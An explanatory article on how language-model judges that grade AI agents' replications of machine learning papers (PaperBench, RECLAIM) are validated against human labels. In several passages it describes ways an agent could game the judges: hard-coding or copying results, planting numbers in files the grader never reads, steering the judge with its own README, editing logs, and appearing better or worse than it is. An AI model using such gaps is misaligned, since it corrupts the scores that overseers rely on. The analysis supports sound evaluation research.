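# Validating language-model judges that grade agents' replications of machine learning papers

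## How language models grade replication attempts, and how a grader is checked

Replicating a machine learning paper means rebuilding its experiments and checking whether they produce the reported results. Researchers now use replication to test AI agents, which are language models that write code, run it and react to the output over many steps. Replication covers much of what a research engineer does, from reading the paper to debugging a training run, and an agent that could do it alone might speed up AI research. Partly for that reason, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) proposed *PaperBench*, a benchmark built at OpenAI, as a measure of how autonomous a model is.

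Another language model usually grades the attempts. The model, together with its prompts and any tools it may use, is commonly called a judge. Any mistake the judge makes carries over into the agent's published score.

### What an agent hands in

In PaperBench the agent receives a paper and a note of clarifications from its authors. It must write all the code itself, because the rules forbid it to look at the authors' own. What it hands in, the submission, is a repository of source code with a script called reproduce.sh that should run every experiment. After the agent stops, the benchmark copies the repository to a clean machine and runs the script, which leaves behind a log and whatever result files and plots the experiments generate. The clean run is there because an agent can simply type the paper's numbers into a results file. (A script can print typed-in numbers too, so somebody still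 has to read the code.)

Other benchmarks collect much the same material. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent use anything the replicated paper's authors released. Each run leaves a folder with the agent's scripts, a log of its commands, a record of everything it did, a numbered log for each GPU step, and a structured report of what it measured. Hugging Face's public challenge, *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), calls for a logbook that an automated judge then checks. The logbook should have one page per claim, with the exact commands, their output and a downloadable bundle of the whole working directory.

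Starace and colleagues found that an expert takes tens of hours to grade a single replication attempt by hand. Their grading scheme for 20 papers has 8,316 separate items, or about 416 per paper, so even at three minutes an item, grading one attempt would take about 21 hours. They conducted 646 runs, and at 20 hours a run, one person would have needed more than six working years to grade them all.

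### Two forms of grading

PaperBench grades each replication attempt against a rubric for that paper, a tree of requirements that the benchmark's builders wrote with one of the paper's authors. The root is a requirement such as "the core contributions have been reproduced". Its children are the individual contributions, and the builders divided these further until an expert who knows the paper could check each item in under 15 minutes. The judge marks each of the lowest items, called leaf requirements, as a pass or a fail. Every node has a weight relative to its siblings, and a parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores. For example, if a node has three children with weights 2, 1 and 1 and the submission satisfies only the first, the node scores 50%. The root's score is called the Replication Score.

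Leaf requirements come in three types, and the examples that Starace and colleagues give all concern forecasting which examples a language model will forget.

- A Code Development requirement is about whether the source code appears to implement something correctly. In the example, the code must generate a particular model's predictions on a test set and grade them by exact match, in order to build two datasets.
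- An Execution requirement is about whether something happened when reproduce.sh ran. In the example, the evaluation of one forecasting method must have run on every listed combination of model, dataset and fine-tuning setup, and must have recorded the scores.
- A Result Match requirement is about whether the output agrees with the paper. In the example, the recorded scores must show that removing one component of the method lowers the average in every setup.

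Result Match leaves alone would be enough to define replication. The other two types exist to give partial credit, since an agent may write correct code and never get it to run. The judge also sees different files for each type. It sees the source code but no log for Code Development, the source code and log for Execution, and the log and output files but no source code for Result Match. The judge grades one leaf at a time. When a submission is too long for its prompt, it first ranks the files by relevance and reads only the top ten. Then it writes down what a correct solution would look like, compares the files with that, and gives a 1 or a 0.

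RECLAIM grades each replication on a single result instead of a tree. Before any agent runs, Salunkhe and colleagues choose the experiment that needs the fewest resources while still supporting the paper's central claim, and set the value to reach and the tolerance. For SharpZO, a paper on tuning vision-language models, the value is a test accuracy of 79.42% on a set of satellite images. The judge, which they call the auditor, opens the files in the run folder and traces each reported number back to the command that produced it. It can also write and run its own scoring scripts on the saved outputs, but it never repeats the experiment. The auditor gives a score from 0 to 10, and ordinary program code turns the score into a verdict. A score of 8 or more counts as reproduced, and a serious breach of integrity, such as copying a number from the paper, forces a zero.

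A single grading mistake matters less in PaperBench than in RECLAIM. One wrong leaf grade among 400 hardly changes a PaperBench Replication Score, and wrong passes can cancel out wrong fails, but one wrong verdict in RECLAIM turns a failure into a success. A hand-graded submission also yields hundreds of labels for checking a PaperBench judge, but only one for checking RECLAIM's auditor. The PaperBench labels are not fully independent, because a judge that misreads one file may get every requirement about that file wrong.

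### Comparing a judge with an expert

A validation runs the judge on submissions that experts have graded and counts how often the two agree. The expert's grade, called the gold label, is treated as the right answer. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the term calibration set for items that have both a human label and a judge's verdict. Readers misinterpret the agreement counts because the usual summary numbers leave out information that users of the scores need.

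Suppose a rubric has 100 leaf requirements of equal weight. (The numbers here are invented.) An expert passes 40 and fails 60, and a judge grades the same submission:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert passes | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Expert fails | 14 | 46 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all items on which the judge and the expert agree, (36 + 46) of 100, or 0.82. Precision is the share of the judge's passes that the expert also passed, 36 of 50, or 0.72. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of the expert's passes that the judge also passed, 36 of 40, or 0.90. F1, the metric papers on judges quote most readily, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.72 × 0.90 / (0.72 + 0.90) = 0.80. The false-positive rate is the share of the expert's fails that the judge passed, 14 of 60, or 0.23. Specificity is one minus the false-positive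 rate, or 0.77.

Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. A judge that passed half the items at random would agree with this expert on a pass 0.50 × 0.40 = 20% of the time and on a fail 0.50 × 0.60 = 30% of the time, so half of all verdicts would match by chance. Kappa is the observed agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64.

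This judge is lenient. It awards 50 passes where the expert awards 40, and the submission scores 50% instead of 40%. Now give the same submission to a harsh judge:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert passes | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Expert fails | 2 | 58 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The submission drops to 30%. Side by side:

| Measure | Lenient judge | Harsh judge |
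|---|---|---|
| Score given (expert: 40%) | 50% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Precision | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False-positive rate | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Kappa | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Both judges have the same F1, though their scores for the same work differ by 20 points. F1 is twice the number of shared passes divided by the sum of twice the shared passes and all the errors, and wrong passes and wrong fails count equally as errors. Telling whether a judge is too lenient or too strict requires separate precision and recall figures, the false-positive rate alongside recall, or just the two totals of passes.

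The last row is the measure that Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend in place of F1: the average of recall and specificity. It cannot tell these two judges apart either. What it does fix is a different fault of F1, its dependence on how many items truly pass. Keep the lenient judge exactly as it is, with recall 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.23, and give it a weaker and a stronger submission:

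| Expert passes | Judge passes | Precision | F1 | Kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| 40 of 100 | 50 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| 70 of 100 | 70 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

The judge's F1 has doubled even though the judge has not changed. F1 leaves out the items that both graders failed, so it overstates how good any judge is when most items pass. A judge that passed every item without reading it would reach an F1 of 0.82 on the strongest of these submissions. Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy found the judge that ranked the models best in 75% of the simulations, and choosing by F1 found it in 62%.

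Replication scores vary enough to affect how a judge's F1 should be read. In PaperBench's runs, agents earned up to 43% on Code Development requirements but never more than 1.4% on Result Match, so an F1 measured where many items pass is a poor guide to how well a judge grades where almost none do. This is also a reason not to compare the two best-known figures in this field, an F1 of 0.83 for PaperBench's judge and 0.82 for RECLAIM's auditor. The first is computed over single requirements and the second over whole runs, most of which fail.

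### What a validation has to establish

A judge's high agreement with human labels on a test set is useful evidence only if the test submissions resemble the ones the judge will grade, the human labels are reliable, and the judge's errors affect all the agents it grades equally.

Test material needs to resemble the submissions a judge will grade, because a judge's accuracy depends heavily on what it reads. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models as judges of single pass-or-fail requirements. The models judged research reports of about 7,000 tokens (word fragments) and records of coding agents at work of about 49,000 tokens. Neither is a paper replication, but the coding records come close. The highest balanced accuracy was 94.7% on the reports and 89.4% on the coding records. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the smaller models,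 fell from 89.3% to 70.8%, a drop that validation on reports alone would not have revealed. The test was also a little easier than real use, because the team had first removed the roughly 6% of requirements that were ambiguous or impossible to verify. Test material can also differ from real submissions in ways other than length. Submissions that people wrote for the test may lack the faults that agents produce, and Starace and colleagues note that the judge still has to be tested on submissions built to fool it.

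*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that if the human labels contain errors, the measured error rates describe the judge's agreement with the annotator, not with the truth. Suppose 40 of the 100 requirements in the earlier rubric truly pass. A careful expert might wrongly fail 4 of those and wrongly pass 3 of the others. A flawless judge scored against that expert would get an F1 of 0.91.

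Human annotators were roughly as accurate as the best judges in the study by Peng and colleagues. Two groups independently labeled all 2,458 items and agreed on 90.4% of them, a kappa of 0.81. A further round settled the disagreements, and measured against the final answers, the human labels averaged a balanced accuracy of 94.5% on the reports and 90.5% on the coding records. One annotator per item would not have been enough to measure this. Collot and colleagues object to kappa because correcting for chance is beside the point when the truth is known. That is a fair objection, but in replication grading the accepted truth is often one expert's opinion, which may be wrong.

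*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* shows that one can correct for known human error rates if the judge and the human make mistakes independently. That is a strong assumption here, because code that looks right but does not work may well fool both.

A judge that is equally generous to every agent inflates all the scores but mostly preserves the ranking, whereas one that favors some agents can change it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether judges are equally generous, using requirements that a program can check. On a set of coding problems, GPT-5 gave the correct verdict 97% of the time, yet it wrongly passed its own failing code about 20 times as often as failing code from unrelated models. High average accuracy can therefore hide a strong bias. Most of the other judges showed a much milder bias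 on the same problems. On a test of instruction-following, the bias was small and mostly within the noise, and a majority vote of five judges from different developers reduced it but did not remove it.

A judge can also grade some models' answers more accurately than others' without favouring models from its own family. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured recall minus false-positive rate separately for each model under test. This score is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for random guessing. On biology exam questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B scored 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. On mathematics, the two scores were nearly equal. In one of these two subjects, correcting both models' results with error rates measured on just one of them put the wrong model ahead, with apparent confidence. Fiedler advises reporting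 a judge's error rates separately for each model, which requires gold labels for every agent in the comparison.

PaperBench used an OpenAI model, o3-mini, to grade agents from OpenAI and its competitors. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest in the main experiment, at 21.0% against 13.2% for OpenAI's o1, so any favouritism towards OpenAI's agents did not decide first place. RECLAIM's auditor is Claude Sonnet 5, and none of the four agents it graded came from Anthropic. This rules out the simplest kind of self-preference, in which a judge favours agents from its own developer, but not the unevenness that Fiedler measured.

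## Human labels on single requirements: PaperBench's JudgeEval

Before relying on their judge, Starace and colleagues tested it on JudgeEval, a set of replication attempts in which people had graded every leaf requirement by hand. They tried five OpenAI models as the judge and chose o3-mini, which reached an F1 of 0.83. They took this as a sign that the judge is "a reasonable stand-in for a human judge". Whether they are right depends partly on how the judge reads a submission, because the procedure causes some errors whichever model runs it.

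### How SimpleJudge grades one requirement

Starace and colleagues named the judge SimpleJudge. It is not an agent, so it cannot look through the submission on its own or run code. Each leaf requirement goes through four steps.

1. An ordinary program filters the files. For Code Development and Execution leaves it keeps source code, documentation and configuration files, and it drops folders that hold installed libraries. For Result Match leaves it keeps documentation and the kinds of plain-text file that usually hold tables, such as CSV and JSON, provided that the table files changed after reproduce.sh started.
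2. If the remaining files fit into the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) with 10,000 tokens to spare, they all go into the prompt. Otherwise the judge model first receives the paper, the requirement and a list of file names, and ranks the files by relevance. The program then adds the top ten in that order, or fewer if the window fills up.
3. The model receives the paper, the clarifications from its authors, the chosen files, the reproduce.sh script, the log (except for Code Development leaves) and the requirement to grade. For some papers there are extra notes that only the judge gets. The model answers in three parts: its expectations, its findings, and a score with reasons.
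4. A second model, GPT-4o, reads this answer and extracts the score, a short summary of the reasoning and a flag for whether the answer contained a valid score at all.

If a submission has no reproduce.sh, all its Execution and Result Match leaves score zero.

Starace and colleagues describe the judge's prompt inconsistently. They write in the main text that it includes the whole rubric, but in the appendix that it includes only the requirements above the leaf being graded and the siblings that come before it. The prompt they print matches the appendix. The narrower selection makes some sense, since the builders ordered each rubric so that later requirements depend on earlier ones. But the judge is told only what the earlier requirements were, not whether the submission met them. It can fail the requirement that a method exists in the code and then, in a separate call, pass the requirement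 that the method's results match the paper.

Grading a submission this way takes an average of about 50 million input tokens, or roughly 120,000 for each pass-or-fail decision on a typical rubric of 416 leaves.

### What the judge can overlook

The prompt states that the judge has received every file and log in the submission, and instructs it to treat anything missing as a failure. The statement is false when the submission is too long for the context window. If a correct implementation is in the file ranked eleventh, the judge never receives it and so is instructed to fail it. The ranking is also fragile because the model uses only file names. The judge is more likely to receive a loss function in losses.py than the same function in utils2.py.

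Results can also go missing. The filter for Result Match leaves looks for text files that contain tables, so if a submission saves its learning curves only as images and prints no numbers to the log, the judge seems to have nothing to grade. *PaperBench Scoring Design*, from Inspect Evals (a public collection of ready-to-run AI tests), describes another loss in a separate version of the benchmark. That version leaves out files larger than 10 MB when it moves a submission to the clean machine. It keeps a list of their names, but a script that needs one of those files will presumably crash.

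All of these faults make the judge harsher than a human who can browse the whole folder, but others could make it more lenient. On a Result Match leaf, the only code the judge gets is reproduce.sh, so it cannot catch numbers hard-coded in a separate Python program that reproduce.sh runs. The judge can read that program when it grades the Code Development leaves for the same experiment, and it should fail them, but the Result Match leaf would still pass.

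The README may also lead the judge to pass requirements that the agent didn't meet. PaperBench asks agents to write a README describing what they achieved and what the script should produce, and the judge's prompt includes documentation for every requirement type. The judge therefore reads the agent's own account of its success alongside the evidence, though the prompt tells the judge to be strict and thorough.

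Starace and colleagues do not break down JudgeEval's errors by cause, so nobody can tell from their results how often any of this happens.

### The submissions and their labels

JudgeEval uses partial replications of five papers, four from the benchmark and one from its development set. Some submissions were new code, and others were modified versions of the original authors' code. The modified versions cannot be assumed to meet every requirement, because Starace and colleagues found that authors' repositories are often incomplete or buggy, and that none includes the reproduce.sh script that PaperBench requires. The team graded each submission by hand against the paper's rubric and used the grades as gold labels.

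PaperBench does not report how many submissions or labels JudgeEval contains. If each paper contributed one submission and its rubric were of average size, there would be about 2,000 labels. One of the submissions is an attempt at RICE, a reinforcement learning paper whose rubric has 361 leaves, with 178 for Code Development, 170 for Execution and 13 for Result Match. Result Match leaves are also rare in the benchmark as a whole, making up only 566 of its 8,316 leaves (7%), and the median rubric has 21 of them. JudgeEval's figures for Result Match may therefore be based on about a hundred labels.

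### How the five models scored

| Judge model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| o1-mini | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The three reasoning models at the bottom of the table, which work through a problem at length before they answer, all did better than the other two models. GPT-4o-mini, the cheapest, scored only ten points of F1 above guessing. Starace and colleagues chose o3-mini over o1 because it scored almost the same for less than a tenth of the price.

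The overall scores conceal large differences between requirement types. These are the F1 scores for each:

| Judge model | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| o1-mini | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| o3-mini | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| o1 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

Even GPT-4o-mini did better on Result Match than any model did on Code Development. On Result Match, o3-mini's score was 89% of the way from random guessing to a perfect score, compared with 65% on Execution and only 49% on Code Development. Upgrading from GPT-4o to o1 added 14 points on Execution but only 6 on Code Development.

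### Why code is hardest to grade without running it

For a Result Match leaf, the judge compares a number in an output file with a number or trend in the paper. If the script never produced the output, the leaf clearly fails. For an Execution leaf, the log usually contains some trace of the run. There is no such trace for a Code Development leaf, so the judge has to work out what the program would do by reading its code.

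One of the benchmark's requirements, from another reinforcement learning paper, shows how much grading can involve. It calls for code that sorts rewards into 32 bins by rescaling each reward to between 0 and 1, multiplying by 32 and rounding down. A grader has to find the function that does this, make sure the encoder calls it, and check that no configuration file changes the number of bins. The formula also turns a reward of exactly 1 into 32, which is a 33rd bin if the numbering starts at 0. Code that follows the requirement exactly may therefore have a bug, and fixing it means departing from the stated formula. Two careful experts could disagree about how to grade either version.

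Starace and colleagues write that a rubric could in principle consist of Code Development leaves alone, because correct code would produce the paper's results when run. They added the other two leaf types because in practice nobody can fully establish that code is correct without running it.

Some of the disagreement on these leaves may also come from the human graders, since people make mistakes too when they read code without running it. Starace and colleagues do not say whether their human graders used only the files that the judge receives for each type of leaf. A grader who saw in the log that the relevant function had crashed might well fail a Code Development leaf that looks correct from the code alone.

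Judge accuracy on Code Development also matters most for today's scores, because agents earn nearly all their credit there. In the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 35.4% on Code Development requirements, 1.8% on Execution and 0.7% on Result Match. PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper variant of the benchmark, grades only Code Development leaves, so the relevant F1 is 0.72, not 0.83. Starace and colleagues consider 0.72 good enough to track progress on these requirements. They also describe the variant as less robust than the full benchmark, and found that o1's scores on the two correlated only weakly (0.48).

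The mix of types differs so much between papers that the overall 0.83 is a poor guide to the judge's reliability on any one paper. Code Development accounts for 95% of the leaves in the rubric for the paper on forgotten examples, but 6% in the rubric for a paper on training neural networks to solve physics equations. Other things being equal, the judge should be noticeably less reliable on the first paper than on the second.

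### Whether the averages hide leniency

o3-mini's precision equals its recall, but it may not have awarded as many passes as the human did. Equal precision and recall normally imply equal numbers of passes, but these figures are averages, so whether that holds here depends on what they average over.

Starace and colleagues describe their figures as macro-averaged across papers, meaning they computed each metric for each paper and took the plain mean. They do not say how they treated the two possible verdicts. Precision and recall might count passes only, as in the worked examples earlier, or each might be the mean of one figure for passes and another for fails. *FairJudge* (2026), a study that trains models to act as judges, uses the second method, computing F1 separately for each verdict category and averaging the results.

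If JudgeEval's figures count passes only, then o3-mini passed about as many leaves as the humans did, at least on average, which is reassuring. If the figures average over passes and fails, we can learn almost nothing about leniency from them. The lenient judge from the earlier example awarded 50 passes where the expert awarded 40. It was right about 36 of its 50 passes and 46 of its 50 fails, so its precision is 0.72 on passes and 0.92 on fails, or 0.82 on average. Its average recall is 0.83, and its average F1 and accuracy are both 0.82. These figures are nearly the same as o3-mini's, yet this judge inflates the submission's score by ten points.

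GPT-4o-mini's F1 of 0.59 is lower than both its precision and its recall, which cannot happen when all three come from a single table of verdicts. Averaging over verdicts can cause this, as in the results of *FairJudge*, where LLaVA-1.5-7B has a precision of 39.6%, a recall of 30.3% and an F1 of 25.7%. Averaging over papers can also cause it, so the low F1 does not show which method Starace and colleagues used.

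The scores by requirement type are a better clue to whether F1 counts passes only. If it does, a submission's overall F1 is an average of its F1 scores for the three types, each weighted by the number of passes the judge gave plus the number the expert gave. For o1-mini, the scores are 0.67 for Code Development, 0.74 for Execution and 0.80 for Result Match, and the overall score in the same table is 0.77. Result Match leaves make up only 7% of the benchmark's leaves, but they would need about half the weight to produce that overall score, even if Code Development leaves had none.

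An F1 averaged over both verdicts does not have to obey this rule, and can be higher for the whole submission than for any single type. If most Code Development leaves pass and most Execution leaves fail, a judge can raise its overall score just by treating the two types differently, without raising its score on either type. So the figures probably average over passes and fails. This is not proof, because taking the mean over five papers can also break the rule. A submission with no passes on one type could have an F1 of zero for that type and lower only that type's mean.

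JudgeEval's published figures probably cannot show whether o3-mini is lenient or harsh. Comparing the total number of passes from the judge with the total from the humans would show it directly, but Starace and colleagues do not report those totals for the whole set.

### How good a stand-in the judge is

There is a reasonable case for using the judge, since an F1 of 0.83 is far above guessing and the alternative is tens of hours of expert work for every attempt. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is less accurate than an expert and can give different grades to the same submission on different runs, and they hope others will improve on it.

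However, JudgeEval never tests a human expert, so the comparison with one is an assumption. In their chart of accuracy against cost, Starace and colleagues give the human grader a perfect score by definition. They report no second human who graded the same leaves, so it is hard to say how good the judge's 0.83 is. The judge would be about as good as a person if two experts agreed with each other at 0.85, but much worse if they agreed at 0.97.

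*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning in German law, avoids this problem. Three people grade each of 45 exam solutions without knowing who or what wrote it, and the judge passes if it differs from the human graders by no more than they differ from one another. JudgeEval would need at least one more set of grades to support that kind of claim.

Another weakness of JudgeEval is that it covers only five papers. With 2,000 independent labels, the margin of error on an accuracy of 0.83 would be less than two percentage points either way. But labels on the same code are not independent, so the true margin is wider. Starace and colleagues defend PaperBench's use of only 20 papers by pointing out that each rubric contains hundreds of separate requirements. That argument is weaker for JudgeEval, because five papers can represent at most five of the 12 areas of machine learning that PaperBench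 covers. Starace and colleagues don't report scores for individual papers or a margin of error, though they say that o1's lead over o3-mini on two of the requirement types may be noise.

PaperBench also used the same five papers to choose the judge and to report its accuracy. This usually overstates the accuracy of the chosen judge. The effect is probably small, because there were only five candidate judges and o1 scored about the same as o3-mini.

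A more serious concern is how little the test submissions resemble what agents hand in. Starace and colleagues do not describe any of them as the work of the agents they tested, and some started from the original authors' code, which agents are not allowed to do. The agents' submissions also do very little when run, with their reproduce.sh scripts finishing in 5.5 minutes on average, although the limit was 12 hours.

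The random-guessing row gives a rough idea of how large the difference is. A judge that flips a coin has a recall of about one half, and its precision is the share of leaves that deserve to pass, so its F1 depends on that share. Random guessing scored an F1 of 0.46 on Result Match leaves. If F1 counts passes only, about 43% of those leaves passed. If it averages over both verdicts, the share was nearer a quarter or three quarters. If only 1.4% of the leaves had passed, which is the agents' best rate, random guessing would have scored 0.03 by the first method or 0.35 by the second. The estimate is crude because there are so few labels, but by either method JudgeEval's submissions contain a far higher share of successful results than agents produce.

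This makes o3-mini's 0.94 on Result Match somewhat less impressive, because the submissions it judged contained plenty of genuine matches. For agents' submissions, what matters is how often the judge passes a failed leaf. That rate can be calculated from JudgeEval's labels, but PaperBench does not report it.

JudgeEval also doesn't include submissions that try to fool the judge. Starace and colleagues say that they cannot rule out loopholes in their grading, and that agents may have reasons to look better or worse than they are. Agents can also produce misleading work unintentionally, since code that looks right but contains one wrong line is common. Research on other kinds of text suggests that judges are bad at noticing such errors. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges in four subject areas, using small edits that either preserved or changed the quality being judged.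 The judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdicts when the quality was unchanged, but only 0.319 for changing them when it was different.

None of those texts were paper replications, but the same test would be easy to run on JudgeEval. A tester could take a submission that satisfies the requirement about 32 bins, change the code to use 31, and check whether the judge detects the change. Agreement with human labels on whole submissions does not measure this, because a judge can grade many leaves correctly from general signs, such as whether a file on the right subject exists.

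In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, a simple predictor that looked only at the surface form of the text reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public datasets. JudgeEval's only baseline is random guessing. A baseline that passed every leaf for which a suitably named file existed would be harder to beat, and would better show how much of the 0.83 comes from reading the code.

These gaps limit the claim that the judge can replace a human grader. The evidence for it is strongest on Execution leaves in honest submissions, where the judge did well and there are a fair number of labels. The evidence is weakest on Code Development leaves in agent-written submissions, and these leaves produce most of the points in PaperBench's published scores.

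### JudgeEval and newer models

All these figures describe models from 2024 and the very beginning of 2025. Starace and colleagues published PaperBench in the ICML proceedings in July 2025, and no JudgeEval scores for later models seem to have appeared since. In December 2025, Inspect Evals' version of the benchmark still gave o3-mini as the example judge. Its maintainers advise users to keep the same judge when they compare agents, which makes scores comparable but also retains the older judge's errors. Their version of SimpleJudge accepts only OpenAI models because it counts tokens with a tool made for them, so users have to change the code to use another developer's model as the judge.

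Newer models would very likely do better. The best of the judges that Peng and colleagues tested in 2026 did well even on long records of coding agents' work, although by a different metric and on different material. A larger context window alone would help, since SimpleJudge ranks and drops files only when a submission does not fit. But even with better reasoning, the judge would still have no source code for Result Match leaves and no way to run anything.

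The code for PaperBench is public in OpenAI's *Frontier Evals*, a repository of tests for advanced models, which makes it easier to try a current model as the judge. Almost all the original authors' code is also online, and Starace and colleagues warned that future models might learn it in training and score too well as agents. Judges' scores could be inflated too, because some of JudgeEval's submissions are modified copies of that code, and a model that has memorized the original could spot what is missing without understanding the program. A test of whether a 2026 judge is really better at grading should therefore also include new submissions, preferably written by the agents it will grade.

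## Human verdicts on whole attempts: RECLAIM and other studies

RECLAIM gives more direct evidence than JudgeEval of how well a judge grades agents' own work, because people scored the same runs that produced RECLAIM's published results. Salunkhe and colleagues gave each of four agents one attempt at each of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference. Of the 400 planned runs, 396 started, and human graders scored all 396. Measured against the human grades, the auditor's "reproduced" verdicts had an F1 of 0.82.

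That is encouraging, but the paper's account of the validation gives no other measure of agreement. Readers have to infer anything more about the auditor's errors from how it works and from other counts in the paper.

### How the auditor scores a run

The auditor is Claude Sonnet 5. It can list the files in a run's folder, read text files, run shell commands and write new files, but it can't overwrite anything the agent left behind. It gets at most 25 rounds of tool use per run, and each command times out after 60 seconds. The prompt contains the paper's claim, the target result, a list of the files, a fixed rubric, and instructions to treat the agent's report as unverified and to start by assuming a low score.

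Suppose an agent reports a test accuracy of 78.9% for SharpZO, where the target is 79.42%. The auditor opens the log that the report cites and looks for the command that printed the number. It checks that the command used the right model, the right amount of training data and the test set of satellite images. If the agent saved its predictions, the auditor can write a short script to recount the correct ones. Then it compares the result with the target. If the paper states no tolerance, RECLAIM accepts any result within 5% of the target, here roughly 75.4% to 83.4%.

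Of the 100 papers, 62 have a single number as their target, as SharpZO does. Most of the others require the agent to beat a stated baseline (21 papers) or clear a threshold (14).

The auditor gives the run the highest score whose conditions the evidence meets:

| Score | Condition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Right experiment, target met, no flags, random seed fixed or results averaged | Reproduced |
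| 9 | The same, but from a single run without a fixed seed | Reproduced |
| 8 | Target met, with minor flags or one medium flag shown not to affect the result | Reproduced |
| 7 | Just outside the tolerance, or inside it with an unresolved departure from the protocol | Partial |
| 6 | Right quantity measured, but the result clearly misses the target | Partial |
| 5 | No evaluation code from the authors, an honest reconstruction, a different result | Not reproduced |
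| 4 | Something ran but was far off, or the agent never validated its own version of the method | Not reproduced |
| 3 | Time or compute ran out before the experiment gave a number | Not reproduced |
| 2 | The code failed before the experiment was properly under way | Not reproduced |
| 1 | No evidence that anything ran, or too little to grade | Unverifiable |
| 0 | A serious breach of integrity | Disqualified |

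The auditor flags each violation it finds as low, medium or high severity. High-severity violations include copying a number from the paper, hard-coding a constant as the result, and reporting some other quantity in place of the target. Ordinary code then sets the score to 0 if any flag is high severity, and to 1 if the auditor gave a score of 6 or more but recorded that it could not verify that the experiment ran.

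The code makes verdicts consistent, but it cannot correct a wrong finding. The auditor still chooses the severity of each flag, and for a run that meets its target, that choice can determine whether the score is 8 or 0. The auditor raised 641 flags on the 372 runs for which Salunkhe and colleagues give a breakdown, and 53 of those runs had at least one high-severity flag. In all, the auditor disqualified 55 runs.

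They do not report whether the human graders agreed with those flags. The nearest evidence concerns published code, not agents' attempts. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues describe AuditOwl, which uses a language model to compare a paper's claims with its authors' code. Eleven machine learning researchers checked 120 of its findings, spread over 30 papers, and judged 1.7% incorrect and 10% either incorrect or trivial. A language model's specific complaints about research code can therefore be right nearly all the time. But AuditOwl puts each finding through a second, adversarial check to remove false alarms, while RECLAIM's auditor has no such check. The researchers also checked only the problems AuditOwl reported, so these error rates do not count the problems it missed. In RECLAIM, missed problems are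 the errors that let a bad run pass.

### Where the auditor is likely to go wrong

The boundary between 7 and 8 deserves the most attention because it separates a partial result from a reproduction. Of the 73 runs the auditor passed, 52 scored exactly 8. If the auditor had scored each of those runs one point lower, RECLAIM would have reported 21 reproductions.

A run that meets the numerical target can still fall on either side of this boundary. For example, if the SharpZO agent had reached 78.9% with a different batch size from the paper's, the run could have scored 8 if the evidence showed that the change did not affect what the experiment measures, but would have scored 7 if that was unclear. Two careful people could easily disagree about this without either misreading a log.

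Weaknesses in the evidence could make the auditor too lenient. An agent can write to the folder that holds its command log and the record of its actions, and Salunkhe and colleagues added no check for tampering, so the auditor has to trace numbers through files that the agent could have edited. The report form also asks the agent to name the files that the auditor should open first. The auditor has only 25 rounds, while the agent may take up to 300, so the auditor has to be selective, and the list may steer it towards the agent's best evidence.

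Recomputing results helps only partly, because the system deletes very large files before the audit and a 60-second limit rules out most serious computation. The auditor can probably rescore saved predictions but seldom rerun a trained model.

Other parts of the design tend to make the auditor harsher. It starts from a low score, gives no credit for a number it cannot trace, and gives none to an agent that reports a missing dataset or model. The team had already removed papers with missing material. So there are reasons to expect errors in both directions, and the design alone does not show which kind is more common.

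### What the human check establishes

Three people scored the 396 runs, one person per run. They worked from the same folder, claim and rubric as the auditor and did not see its score or verdict.

The check avoids JudgeEval's biggest problem because it tests the auditor on the same runs the auditor has to grade. These runs contain agents' real mistakes, including dishonest or careless ones, in the proportions in which they occur. They also cover all 100 papers, while JudgeEval covers five.

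Salunkhe and colleagues do not report how many runs the humans passed, so the F1 of 0.82 cannot be converted into an exact number of disagreements. If the humans passed 73 runs, as the auditor did, then both passed about 60 of the same runs, and each passed about 13 that the other failed. Other human totals could give the same F1, with more errors in one direction than in the other. The omission is frustrating because people scored every run, and their count would make a better headline figure than the auditor's.

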